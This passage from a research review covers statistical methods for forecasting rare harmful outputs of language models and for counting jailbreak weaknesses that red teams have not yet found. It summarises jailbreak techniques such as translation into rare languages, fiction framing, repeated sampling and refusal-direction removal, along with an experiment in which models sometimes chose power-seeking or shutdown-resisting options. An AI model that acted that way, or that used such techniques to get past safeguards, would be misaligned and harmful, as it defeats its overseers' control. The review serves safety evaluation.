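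Behaviour frequency counts the queries that produce the behaviour with a probability of at least τ, the threshold the tester considers routine. To forecast it, the tester finds the rarity at which the line reaches τ. In the example above, the line reaches 50% at about one query in 47 million.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulation, drawing most probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the line. Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst query looks tolerable. In the example, 100,000 queries would include about 1,000 with p of at least 0.001, of which about 100 would have p of at least 0.01 and about ten at least 0.046. Together, these queries give a chance of over 90% of at least one harmful answer, even though the worst query elicits one only 13% of the time.

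### Results on chemical and biological misuse

To test the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes little compute.

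The researchers split the queries into separate test and deployment sets, used the test set to forecast the worst query in the deployment set, and compared the forecast with the actual result. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores, whereas the researchers' own method fits a line to the ten highest.

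The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten. For the overall error to be so high, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The probabilities were usually tiny, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

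The Gumbel-tail method's average error in forecasting worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. The baseline barely improved, because most of the extra queries were ordinary ones that provide little information about the extremes.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to wrongly believe a model is safe. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time and usually by a larger margin. The consequences were worst for behaviour frequency, because a bell curve that puts the extreme scores slightly too low can make a query that crosses the threshold look thousands of times rarer than it is.

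The aggregate-risk test covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues built them by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. The test therefore contained no queries rarer than one in 100,000.

#### Sampled answers

The probability of one fixed answer is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer, as in the many-shot experiments. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers where harmful ones were very rare. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword essential to the dangerous process.

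Worst-query forecasts were now off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for the simple assumption that the worst deployment query would match the worst test query. Part of the improvement over the main experiment came from the larger probabilities, because if the true figure is 60%, a forecast has to be below 2% to be off by a factor of 50.

The most useful result is that the method forecast 75% of the cases where some deployment query reached an elicitation probability of 50% but no test query had. A developer would also need to know how often the method predicts that a deployment query will reach 50% when none does, which this figure doesn't measure.

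#### Misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on failures that need no attacker. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions under each one. One option was always a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose it.

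The Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated 24% of the time. The two methods had similar errors on averages and other summaries over ten questions at once. A model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act, so these results are better evidence about the statistical method than about how dangerous the model is.

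### Measuring rare answers more cheaply

The forecasts depend on accurate estimates of the elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many samples to estimate. For each query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, a tester needs to sample about 10,000 answers to expect a single harmful one.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of the problem, which was how often random input would make a tiny language model, with one to four layers, output one particular token. They used about four billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs of the model.

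Importance sampling did best. It searches for inputs that are likely to trigger the token, then corrects the estimate for over-representing them. The other method ran the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to its internal values and extrapolated to the tail. Both methods beat plain random sampling.

The search can also fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. They also compared two ways of extrapolating from internal values, one of which tended to overestimate. That method did worse when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A tester looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that tends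 to overestimate.

In April 2026, a paper by some of the researchers who had studied jailbreak transfer applied importance sampling to whole harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of each target model by partly removing its refusal direction. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

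p ≈ average of [P(answer from original) / P(answer from unsafe version)] × verdict

The verdict is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Then p is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful, while 500 from the original would probably include no harmful answers.

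If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, most of its harmful answers are ones the original would almost never produce, and a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models and sometimes switched to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

On five open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions. It requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could replace the fixed sentences in the Gumbel-tail method, though they did not test the combination.

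#### The same request in different words

More efficient measurements made it possible to check how much a request's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more persuasive. Elicitation probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. With 100 samples per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and to 61% of the most dangerous paraphrases.

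A test set with one wording per request misses much of the variation that a forecast has to capture, because p depends on the wording as well as the request.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst query among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of queries with p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the test set and a random split would leave paraphrases of the same request in both.

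### How the forecast can go wrong

There are only ten points, and chance affects all of them. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the effect of this when the tail really is straight. For a tenfold extrapolation, the forecast is too high on average, by about as much as the worst query would worsen if the deployment were 2.2 times larger. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates than overestimates. Individual forecasts still vary widely around the average.

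Fitting more points would reduce the scatter, but the extra points come from more ordinary queries, which may not lie on the same line. The ten highest-scoring queries are the top 1% of a set of 1,000, but they are the top 10% of a set of 100 and so barely count as its tail.

A more serious problem arises when the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a technique that works far better than the rest. A test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. The line is then based only on the common queries and can be far too low, even though both sets come from the same source. No statistical method can recover information about a technique that does not appear in the test set.

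Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on 85,601 real user messages to chatbots, all labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no clear trend by model size.

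These tests were harsher than those of Jones and colleagues. The test sets had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the data, and an offensive first word isn't the same as a harmful answer. But in a separate analysis of one small model, larger test sets did not remove the error. Tenfold forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so a fixed safety margin would not correct them.

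Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its scores lie closer to a line. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error for a very small model by a factor of about three, but nobody has tried it on a frontier model.

#### When deployment differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they guarantee this in their experiments by randomly dividing one pool of queries. In deployment, real users may ask for different things. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still have very different worst queries once the deployment is large enough. In an experiment where a model had to protect a password, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest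 family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates also varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Developers can make tests more realistic by using past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a newer one write the next reply. They predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, then checked the predictions after release. Most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4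 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools accurately. With a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

That is encouraging for ordinary use, where this month's conversations resemble last month's. But Williams and colleagues predicted average rates, not the worst query, and old conversations contain only attacks that people had already tried.

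This forecast is less reliable against adaptive attackers, as are forecasts for repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who write every query in advance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may reach the dangerous queries much sooner than the line predicts.

#### Beyond three orders of magnitude

The longest extrapolation of worst-query risk that Jones and colleagues checked was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Within that range, forecasts were not much less accurate for larger deployments. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.29 orders of magnitude for a deployment of 10,000 queries and 1.43 for one of 80,000.

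Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-billion chance, p, of eliciting the behaviour. On one plausible trend line, the worst query's −log p falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in queries. On another, it falls by 20%. At 100,000 queries, the two forecasts of p differ by a factor of about 34. At a billion, p is about 1 in 60,000 with the 10% rate and about 1 in 230 with the 20% rate.

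After release, a developer can shorten the extrapolation by using live traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refitting the line as more arrive. Forecasting the next billion queries from 100 million real ones extends the data only about tenfold, and each refit includes new kinds of query that people have started to send.

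## How many weaknesses remain that nobody has found?

A forecast of the worst query doesn't reveal how many separate weaknesses a red team has missed. Biologists have a similar problem with rare species. The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. According to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015), he had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times. The statistician Ronald Fisher gave him an answer, which Good and Toulmin later improved. It alternately adds and subtracts these counts:

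118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … ≈ 75 new species

Corbet had nearly missed the species he caught only once, so a long list of them suggested that he had missed many others entirely. A red team can reason the same way if it treats each attempt as a trap and each working technique as a species.

### What a clean test can rule out

Sometimes no attack works at all. If each independent test has a probability p of exposing a failure, the chance of n tests exposing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

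p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 300 clean tests the bound is about 1%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%. The same calculation gave the earlier bound of 0.3% on universal jailbreaks from Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random attacks. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the rule in 1983 and, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), stressed that zero events do not imply zero risk.

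*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight public test suites. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%. But a model that fails once in 1,000 tests would still have a 59% chance of getting that clean result. Kaur used the suites' sizes and assumed the failure rates, so the calculations show what a clean result could prove but don't measure any model's safety.

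The rule requires independent tests, but test suites often contain many variations on a few templates. A standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation.

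The prompts in an adaptive attack are even less independent. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the model's last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial needs a fresh start, for example with a different expert. If ten such campaigns all fail, the rule's exact form only gives an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate per campaign.

### What the rare finds reveal

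Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 60 succeed, using 20 different techniques. Eight techniques succeed once each, four succeed twice each, and the other eight account for the remaining 44 successes.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new working technique:

chance of a new technique ≈ f₁/n

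Here f₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once and n is the number of attempts, so the chance is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. If the 1,000 attempts were shuffled, the last one would reveal a new technique only if it succeeded with a technique that no other attempt succeeded with. Eight of the 1,000 attempts meet that condition, and the next attempt should be about as likely to meet it.

The estimate of 0.8% is rough because it rests on only eight single finds. A common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be double the estimate or close to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, but with 1,000 attempts it allows an error of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful here.

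The Chao1 estimate gives the total number of techniques, including those not yet found. If f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, then

total ≈ techniques found + f₁²/(2f₂)

In the example, this gives 20 + 64/8 = 28, so at least eight working techniques probably remain to be found. If every technique is equally easy to find and turns up λ times on average, the numbers of techniques seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f₁²/(2f₂) equals the number unseen. When some techniques are harder to find than others, more remain unseen than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound, at least on average.

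#### Deciding what counts as one technique

Suppose a reviewer decides that six of the eight techniques seen once are variants of techniques the team has seen at least three times. That leaves 14 techniques, with two seen once and four seen twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new technique falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, and Chao1 falls from 28 to 14.5. The estimated number of undiscovered techniques therefore drops from eight to 0.5, even though the model and the attempts are the same.

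Splitting techniques has the opposite effect. If every distinct text counts as its own technique and no text repeats, each of the 60 successes is a different technique, found only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 6%, the same as the attack success rate, and Chao1 is undefined because f₂ is zero.

The same thing happens with real data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a wearable sensor's use falls into situations with few recorded examples. When situations were defined by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the type of activity, their number rose from 14 to 78, and the poorly covered share rose too. With even finer categories, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples.

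Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models to list theorems and estimated how many more each model knew. When they counted only results with "theorem" in the name, GPT-4o had listed 702, and they estimated that it knew 1,189 in total. Including laws, lemmas and similar results raised the number listed by 39% but doubled the estimate, to 2,410.

A red team should therefore define a technique before it starts counting. A developer could sensibly treat two successes as the same technique if one repair would stop both, though the count then depends on the repair. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a trained classifier stopped many altered attacks that got past text-matching rules, so the same successes might count as one weakness if the repair is a classifier and several if it is a set of text-matching rules.

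### Comparing two teams

Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two independent searches. Biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check how many of a second catch already have marks. For two red teams, the estimate is

total ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If team A finds 20 techniques, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then team B found half of team A's techniques. It therefore probably found about half of all techniques, so the estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five that neither has found.

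Estimating the number of undiscovered weaknesses from the overlap between two teams' findings works only if each team is equally likely to find a technique whether or not the other team finds it. If the teams read the same papers and use the same tools, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Techniques that are easy for everyone to find have the same effect. The estimate will be too high if the teams search in different places, because their findings will overlap too little.

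Evidence from software testing suggests that the second problem can be serious. *PROBE* (2026) reports that AI coding agents find different bugs from those that a project's maintainers fix. Its 2,445 known bugs are a lower bound on the number originally present, but the data give no upper bound. Human and automated red teams may also find different weaknesses. Using both would then uncover more weaknesses, but comparing their results would be a poor basis for a capture–recapture estimate.

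### From software testing to AI agents

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these species estimates to fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Crashes are usually too rare to count, so his main example treated each path that inputs take through the code as a species. An input that causes an undiscovered crash also takes an undiscovered path, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new crash.

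In a test of an image-processing library, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash. It had taken 447 program paths exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. These estimates are much more informative than a record of no crashes, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of a program path, and a red team that counts only successes cannot make the same kind of estimate.

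The estimates of the total were less stable. The total calculated from Böhme's figures was about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore about 18% above the final one. Both early estimates were respectable as forecasts, but the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths the fuzzer went on to find, so a Chao1 estimate from one campaign is not a guaranteed minimum.

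Böhme also gives a formula for predicting what further testing will find. For the 20-technique example, it predicts about five new techniques in another 1,000 attempts under the original grouping, and about half a technique after the merger. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies f₁/n to a sample of real users instead of a fuzzer, to estimate the chance that the next user meets a defect that testing missed. A defect that many people would meet therefore counts for more than one in an obscure menu. The method needs automatic records of how many users each defect affects. Ordinary bug reports don't provide this count, because people file most defects only once, however many users meet them.

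Their bound holds on average but often fails in individual samples. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who wants 95% confidence needs to add a margin for sampling error. They tested the method only on simulated data.

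*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) also examines the chance of meeting an undiscovered failure, in this case with AI agents. The study used 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A judge model described the failures, and its descriptions formed 538 types. Li, Hays and colleagues simulated testing by drawing sessions at random. The chance that the next session would show an unseen type of failure started at about 15% and was still just under 10% after 3,000 sessions. Evidently, either most types were rare or the categories were very fine.

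Testers can check Li and colleagues' bound as often as they like, because it has at least a 95% chance of holding throughout the test. With an ordinary confidence bound, a tester who recalculates after every session and stops as soon as the bound looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. With accurate labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify with Li and colleagues' bound that the chance of a new type was below 10%.

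These sessions were ordinary use, not attacks. Good–Turing estimates have been tested mainly in settings like this one, in fuzzing and in simulations, and the evidence for Chao1 is similar. Applying these estimates to jailbreaks, or using capture–recapture with two red teams, is a reasonable proposal, but results from other settings don't establish how accurate these methods would be for jailbreaks.

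### Which assumptions hold for language models?

Böhme's method assumes that the odds of finding each species stay roughly constant, which is true for random draws from a fixed pool of attacks but not for a red team that learns from its successes. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), automated attackers became more successful over 12 rounds, but the variety of their attacks on each harmful behaviour fell by 37% to 39%. Part of that fall came from changes in the length of the attacks, and the experiment had no comparison group. An attacker whose attacks become less varied produces many repeats and few single finds, so the Good–Turing estimate falls even if the model has as many weaknesses as before.

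Fuzzers adapt too, and Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well because the odds changed more and more slowly as testing continued. But his fuzzer ran about 125 million inputs in a day. A red team with 1,000 attempts may stop while its methods are still changing quickly. It could base the estimate only on a separate set of attempts drawn at random from a fixed pool.

The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is false for most chatbots. Evaluators can fix this by counting attempts, each of which includes the model's random choices, and by not marking a prompt as safe after a few refusals. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined prompts that had produced no failures in five tries. Further testing of the 10% that its method ranked as riskiest found 25.4% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model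 and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from testing a random tenth of the prompts.

Judging errors are especially harmful here because they tend to look like single finds. In the 20-technique example, 940 attempts failed. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers, as the one FAR.AI checked did, would add about 22 false successes. If each looked like a new technique, the number of single finds would rise from eight to 30, the Good–Turing estimate from 0.8% to 3%, and Chao1 from 28 to about 155. People should therefore read the answers behind all single and double finds before anyone calculates these figures, which in this case means fewer than 40 answers.

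The estimates cover only weaknesses that the team's methods could have found. A team that writes only in English learns nothing about techniques that need another language. Real attackers may also try different attacks from the team's, and better counting can't solve this problem of distribution shift.

### How quickly do failures appear?

Discovery curves, which show how the share of broken tasks grows with effort, do have a direct application to red-team data. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested AI agents on 44 harmful tasks, with an automated attacker that tried up to ten plans per prompt and stopped at the first success. They analysed the results with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here the event is the first jailbreak, and time is the number of plans tried:

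discovery(s) = share of prompts broken by plan s

If all ten plans fail on a prompt, we know only that breaking it takes more than ten, just as we know only a minimum lifespan for a patient who is still alive at the end of a trial. Survival analysis can also estimate the hazard, the chance that the next plan works given that all the earlier ones failed. Talokar and colleagues used this to compare languages and found that attacks in less widely used languages were not consistently more successful.

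To summarise a curve in one number, they add up its height at each plan. Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of prompts within ten plans. If the first agent's failures all come on the first plan, its total is 6.0. If the second agent's all come on the tenth, its total is 0.6. The first agent's higher total reflects that it is much easier to break.

In one test, a score for how fully an agent based on Qwen3-Next carried out the harmful tasks rose only from 67.8 with up to five plans to 72.7 with up to ten. This small gain doesn't mean that few weaknesses remain. The attacker stops after its first success on a prompt, so the scores would be the same whether one technique broke every prompt or each prompt needed a different one.

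#### Why average difficulty is misleading

A team might try to predict its progress from the average chance of finding a weakness. In September 2026, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) showed that this overstates how much repeated testing will cover. If Θ is the chance that one attempt finds a given weakness, and Θ varies between weaknesses, the expected share found after n attempts is

coverage = 1 − average of (1 − Θ)^n ≤ 1 − (1 − average Θ)^n

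The two sides are equal after one attempt, or if every weakness is equally easy to find. Otherwise, later attempts mostly rediscover the easy weaknesses, just as differences in difficulty between requests made the curves for repeated jailbreak attempts rise more slowly.

The paper compares two mixtures with an average chance of 10% and the same correlation between attempts. In one, the chances vary but are never zero. In the other, 47% of weaknesses have no chance of discovery and the rest have a 19% chance. Working out its formulas for several budgets gives these results:

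| Attempts | All equally easy | Varied, none impossible | Some impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 53% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 53% |

After ten attempts, the last two columns are so close that a small test could hardly tell them apart. After 1,000, testing has found almost everything in one case and little more than half in the other. Coverage has a true ceiling only if some weaknesses have exactly zero chance of being found, and no finite test can distinguish zero from a very small chance without further assumptions. These results are purely mathematical, so they don't show which case describes a real model.

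### Can testing ever find everything?

In October 2026, Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved that repeated testing and repair can empty a finite attack surface. In each round, testers look for attacks that still work and the developer repairs what they find. The theorem needs three conditions. Every unrepaired attack must have at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in each round, every repair must work, and later updates must not undo it. If there are N attacks, then

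P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The chance that any attack remains undiscovered shrinks towards zero as testing continues, so the testers eventually find them all. If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being discovered per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that all have been found. For a million attacks at the same rate, about 1,700 rounds are enough. A version of the proof has been checked by computer, so any doubts concern whether real systems meet its conditions.

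The second example is less encouraging than it looks. If a million attacks each have a 1% chance of discovery, the testers must find an average of 10,000 in the first round. If a team finds only ten per round, the attacks can't all have more than a 0.001% chance of discovery, and the formula then requires about 1.7 million rounds.

An open-ended prompt space makes this much worse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, too many for any team to have a meaningful chance of finding every harmful one. A team that always starts from known techniques may have no chance of finding some prompts, which violates the condition outright.

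Majumdar and Chavan extend their analysis to repairs that stop a whole family of related attacks. Such repairs make testing easier, because testers need to find only one attack from each family instead of every possible wording. If most jailbreaks combine a modest number of familiar skills, as Dabas and colleagues' results suggest, the number of families could be manageable. But each repair would have to cover its entire family, and even Peng and colleagues' best defence missed some altered attacks.

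The attack surface can also grow. Longer prompts, new tools and access to more documents allow attacks that were previously impossible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that testers will still eventually find and repair any particular attack, provided that it stays discoverable and repairs last. But the system can still be vulnerable to some attack at every moment, for example if each week a developer repairs one attack and a new feature introduces another.

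## When does the sample mislead about the real attack surface?

The estimates in earlier sections are only as good as the test results behind them. A judge can score answers wrongly, testers can try different things than real users do, and attackers can change their methods once they meet a defence. Running more tests of the same kind does not fix these problems.

### Judges disagree about the same attack

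Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests from AdvBench and scored the results three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier gave each answer a risk score. A Qwen3 model, used as a judge, also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.

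One attack translated the requests into less widely used languages and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

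No judge was consistently the strictest. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier recorded no successes in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 judge recorded 56. The study has no human labels for individual answers, so it can't show which judge was right in each case.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people. The researchers collected 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced mix of harmful and harmless answers, four other published judges did little better than guessing. On one small model, best-of-N attacks looked the most effective until the researchers corrected for false alarms, which accumulate over many attempts, and then they looked the least effective. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by reading every flagged answer.

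*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports a better result for one of the same judges, which agreed with human labels on 82% of answers in one setting and 90% in another. The two findings are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only answers that had already triggered another judge, which removes most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. Its figures therefore describe difficult cases, which may make up most of a strong model's recorded failures.

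Adding judges helps less than one might hope because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one usually was too.

A judge can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

recorded rate = (share of real successes caught) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

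Suppose attacks actually succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge scores 80% of the answers from each correctly. On model A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless answers, so it records a 46% success rate. On model B, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless answers, so it records 60%. Model B looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. This can happen in practice, since two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as compliance.

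Even a correct verdict that an attack succeeded doesn't show how useful the harmful answer is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks affected models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. On one benchmark, average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 92.4% to 87.3% for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The same attack success rate (ASR) may therefore be more worrying for a more capable model.

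### Success rates that measure different things

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that varying a model's randomness settings was a better attack than a suffix search, with a success rate of 89% against 31% on Llama 2 13B Chat. But the first method had 392 chances at each request, while the second had one. The researchers compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival in one group and three-year survival in the other.

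In experiments on Llama 2, the chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to many others that had almost none. With 49 answers per request, those small chances produced many more successes. The attack's apparent strength came mostly from combining random settings with repeated attempts.

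Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when they changed how many answers each attack could use. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while the fiction attack succeeded on 32% with only one. When both could use up to five, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

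The team also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged. When the model answered each request once, the success rate was zero by all three judges. With 100 answers to each request, the rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the Qwen3 judge and about 42% by a person's informal reading. These are small, old models and the team ran the experiment once, so the exact gaps may not carry over to current products.

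Requests that don't violate a developer's policy, like the political ones that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, can also inflate success rates. In the same collection, plain requests succeeded up to 94% of the time in some categories. The adult content category included harmless questions, such as one about how paid subscriptions work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* suggests that a benchmark can also become outdated when developers change their policies, since models may then legitimately answer some of its requests.

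### What red teams try and what users try

Red teams can only try attacks that they know or can invent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests, sorts published attacks by how they work and includes at least one from each of eight categories. This prevents testers from concentrating on a single favourite. But the benchmark adds no new techniques, so it cannot cover attacks that nobody has published.

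Human testers also favour some attacks over others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the adversarial conversations used impersonation or fictional scenarios, but what the paper calls poisoning attacks succeeded most often, at 17.2%. Encodings and similar disguises succeeded least often, at 9.4%. The overall success rate therefore depended partly on which attacks the participants preferred.

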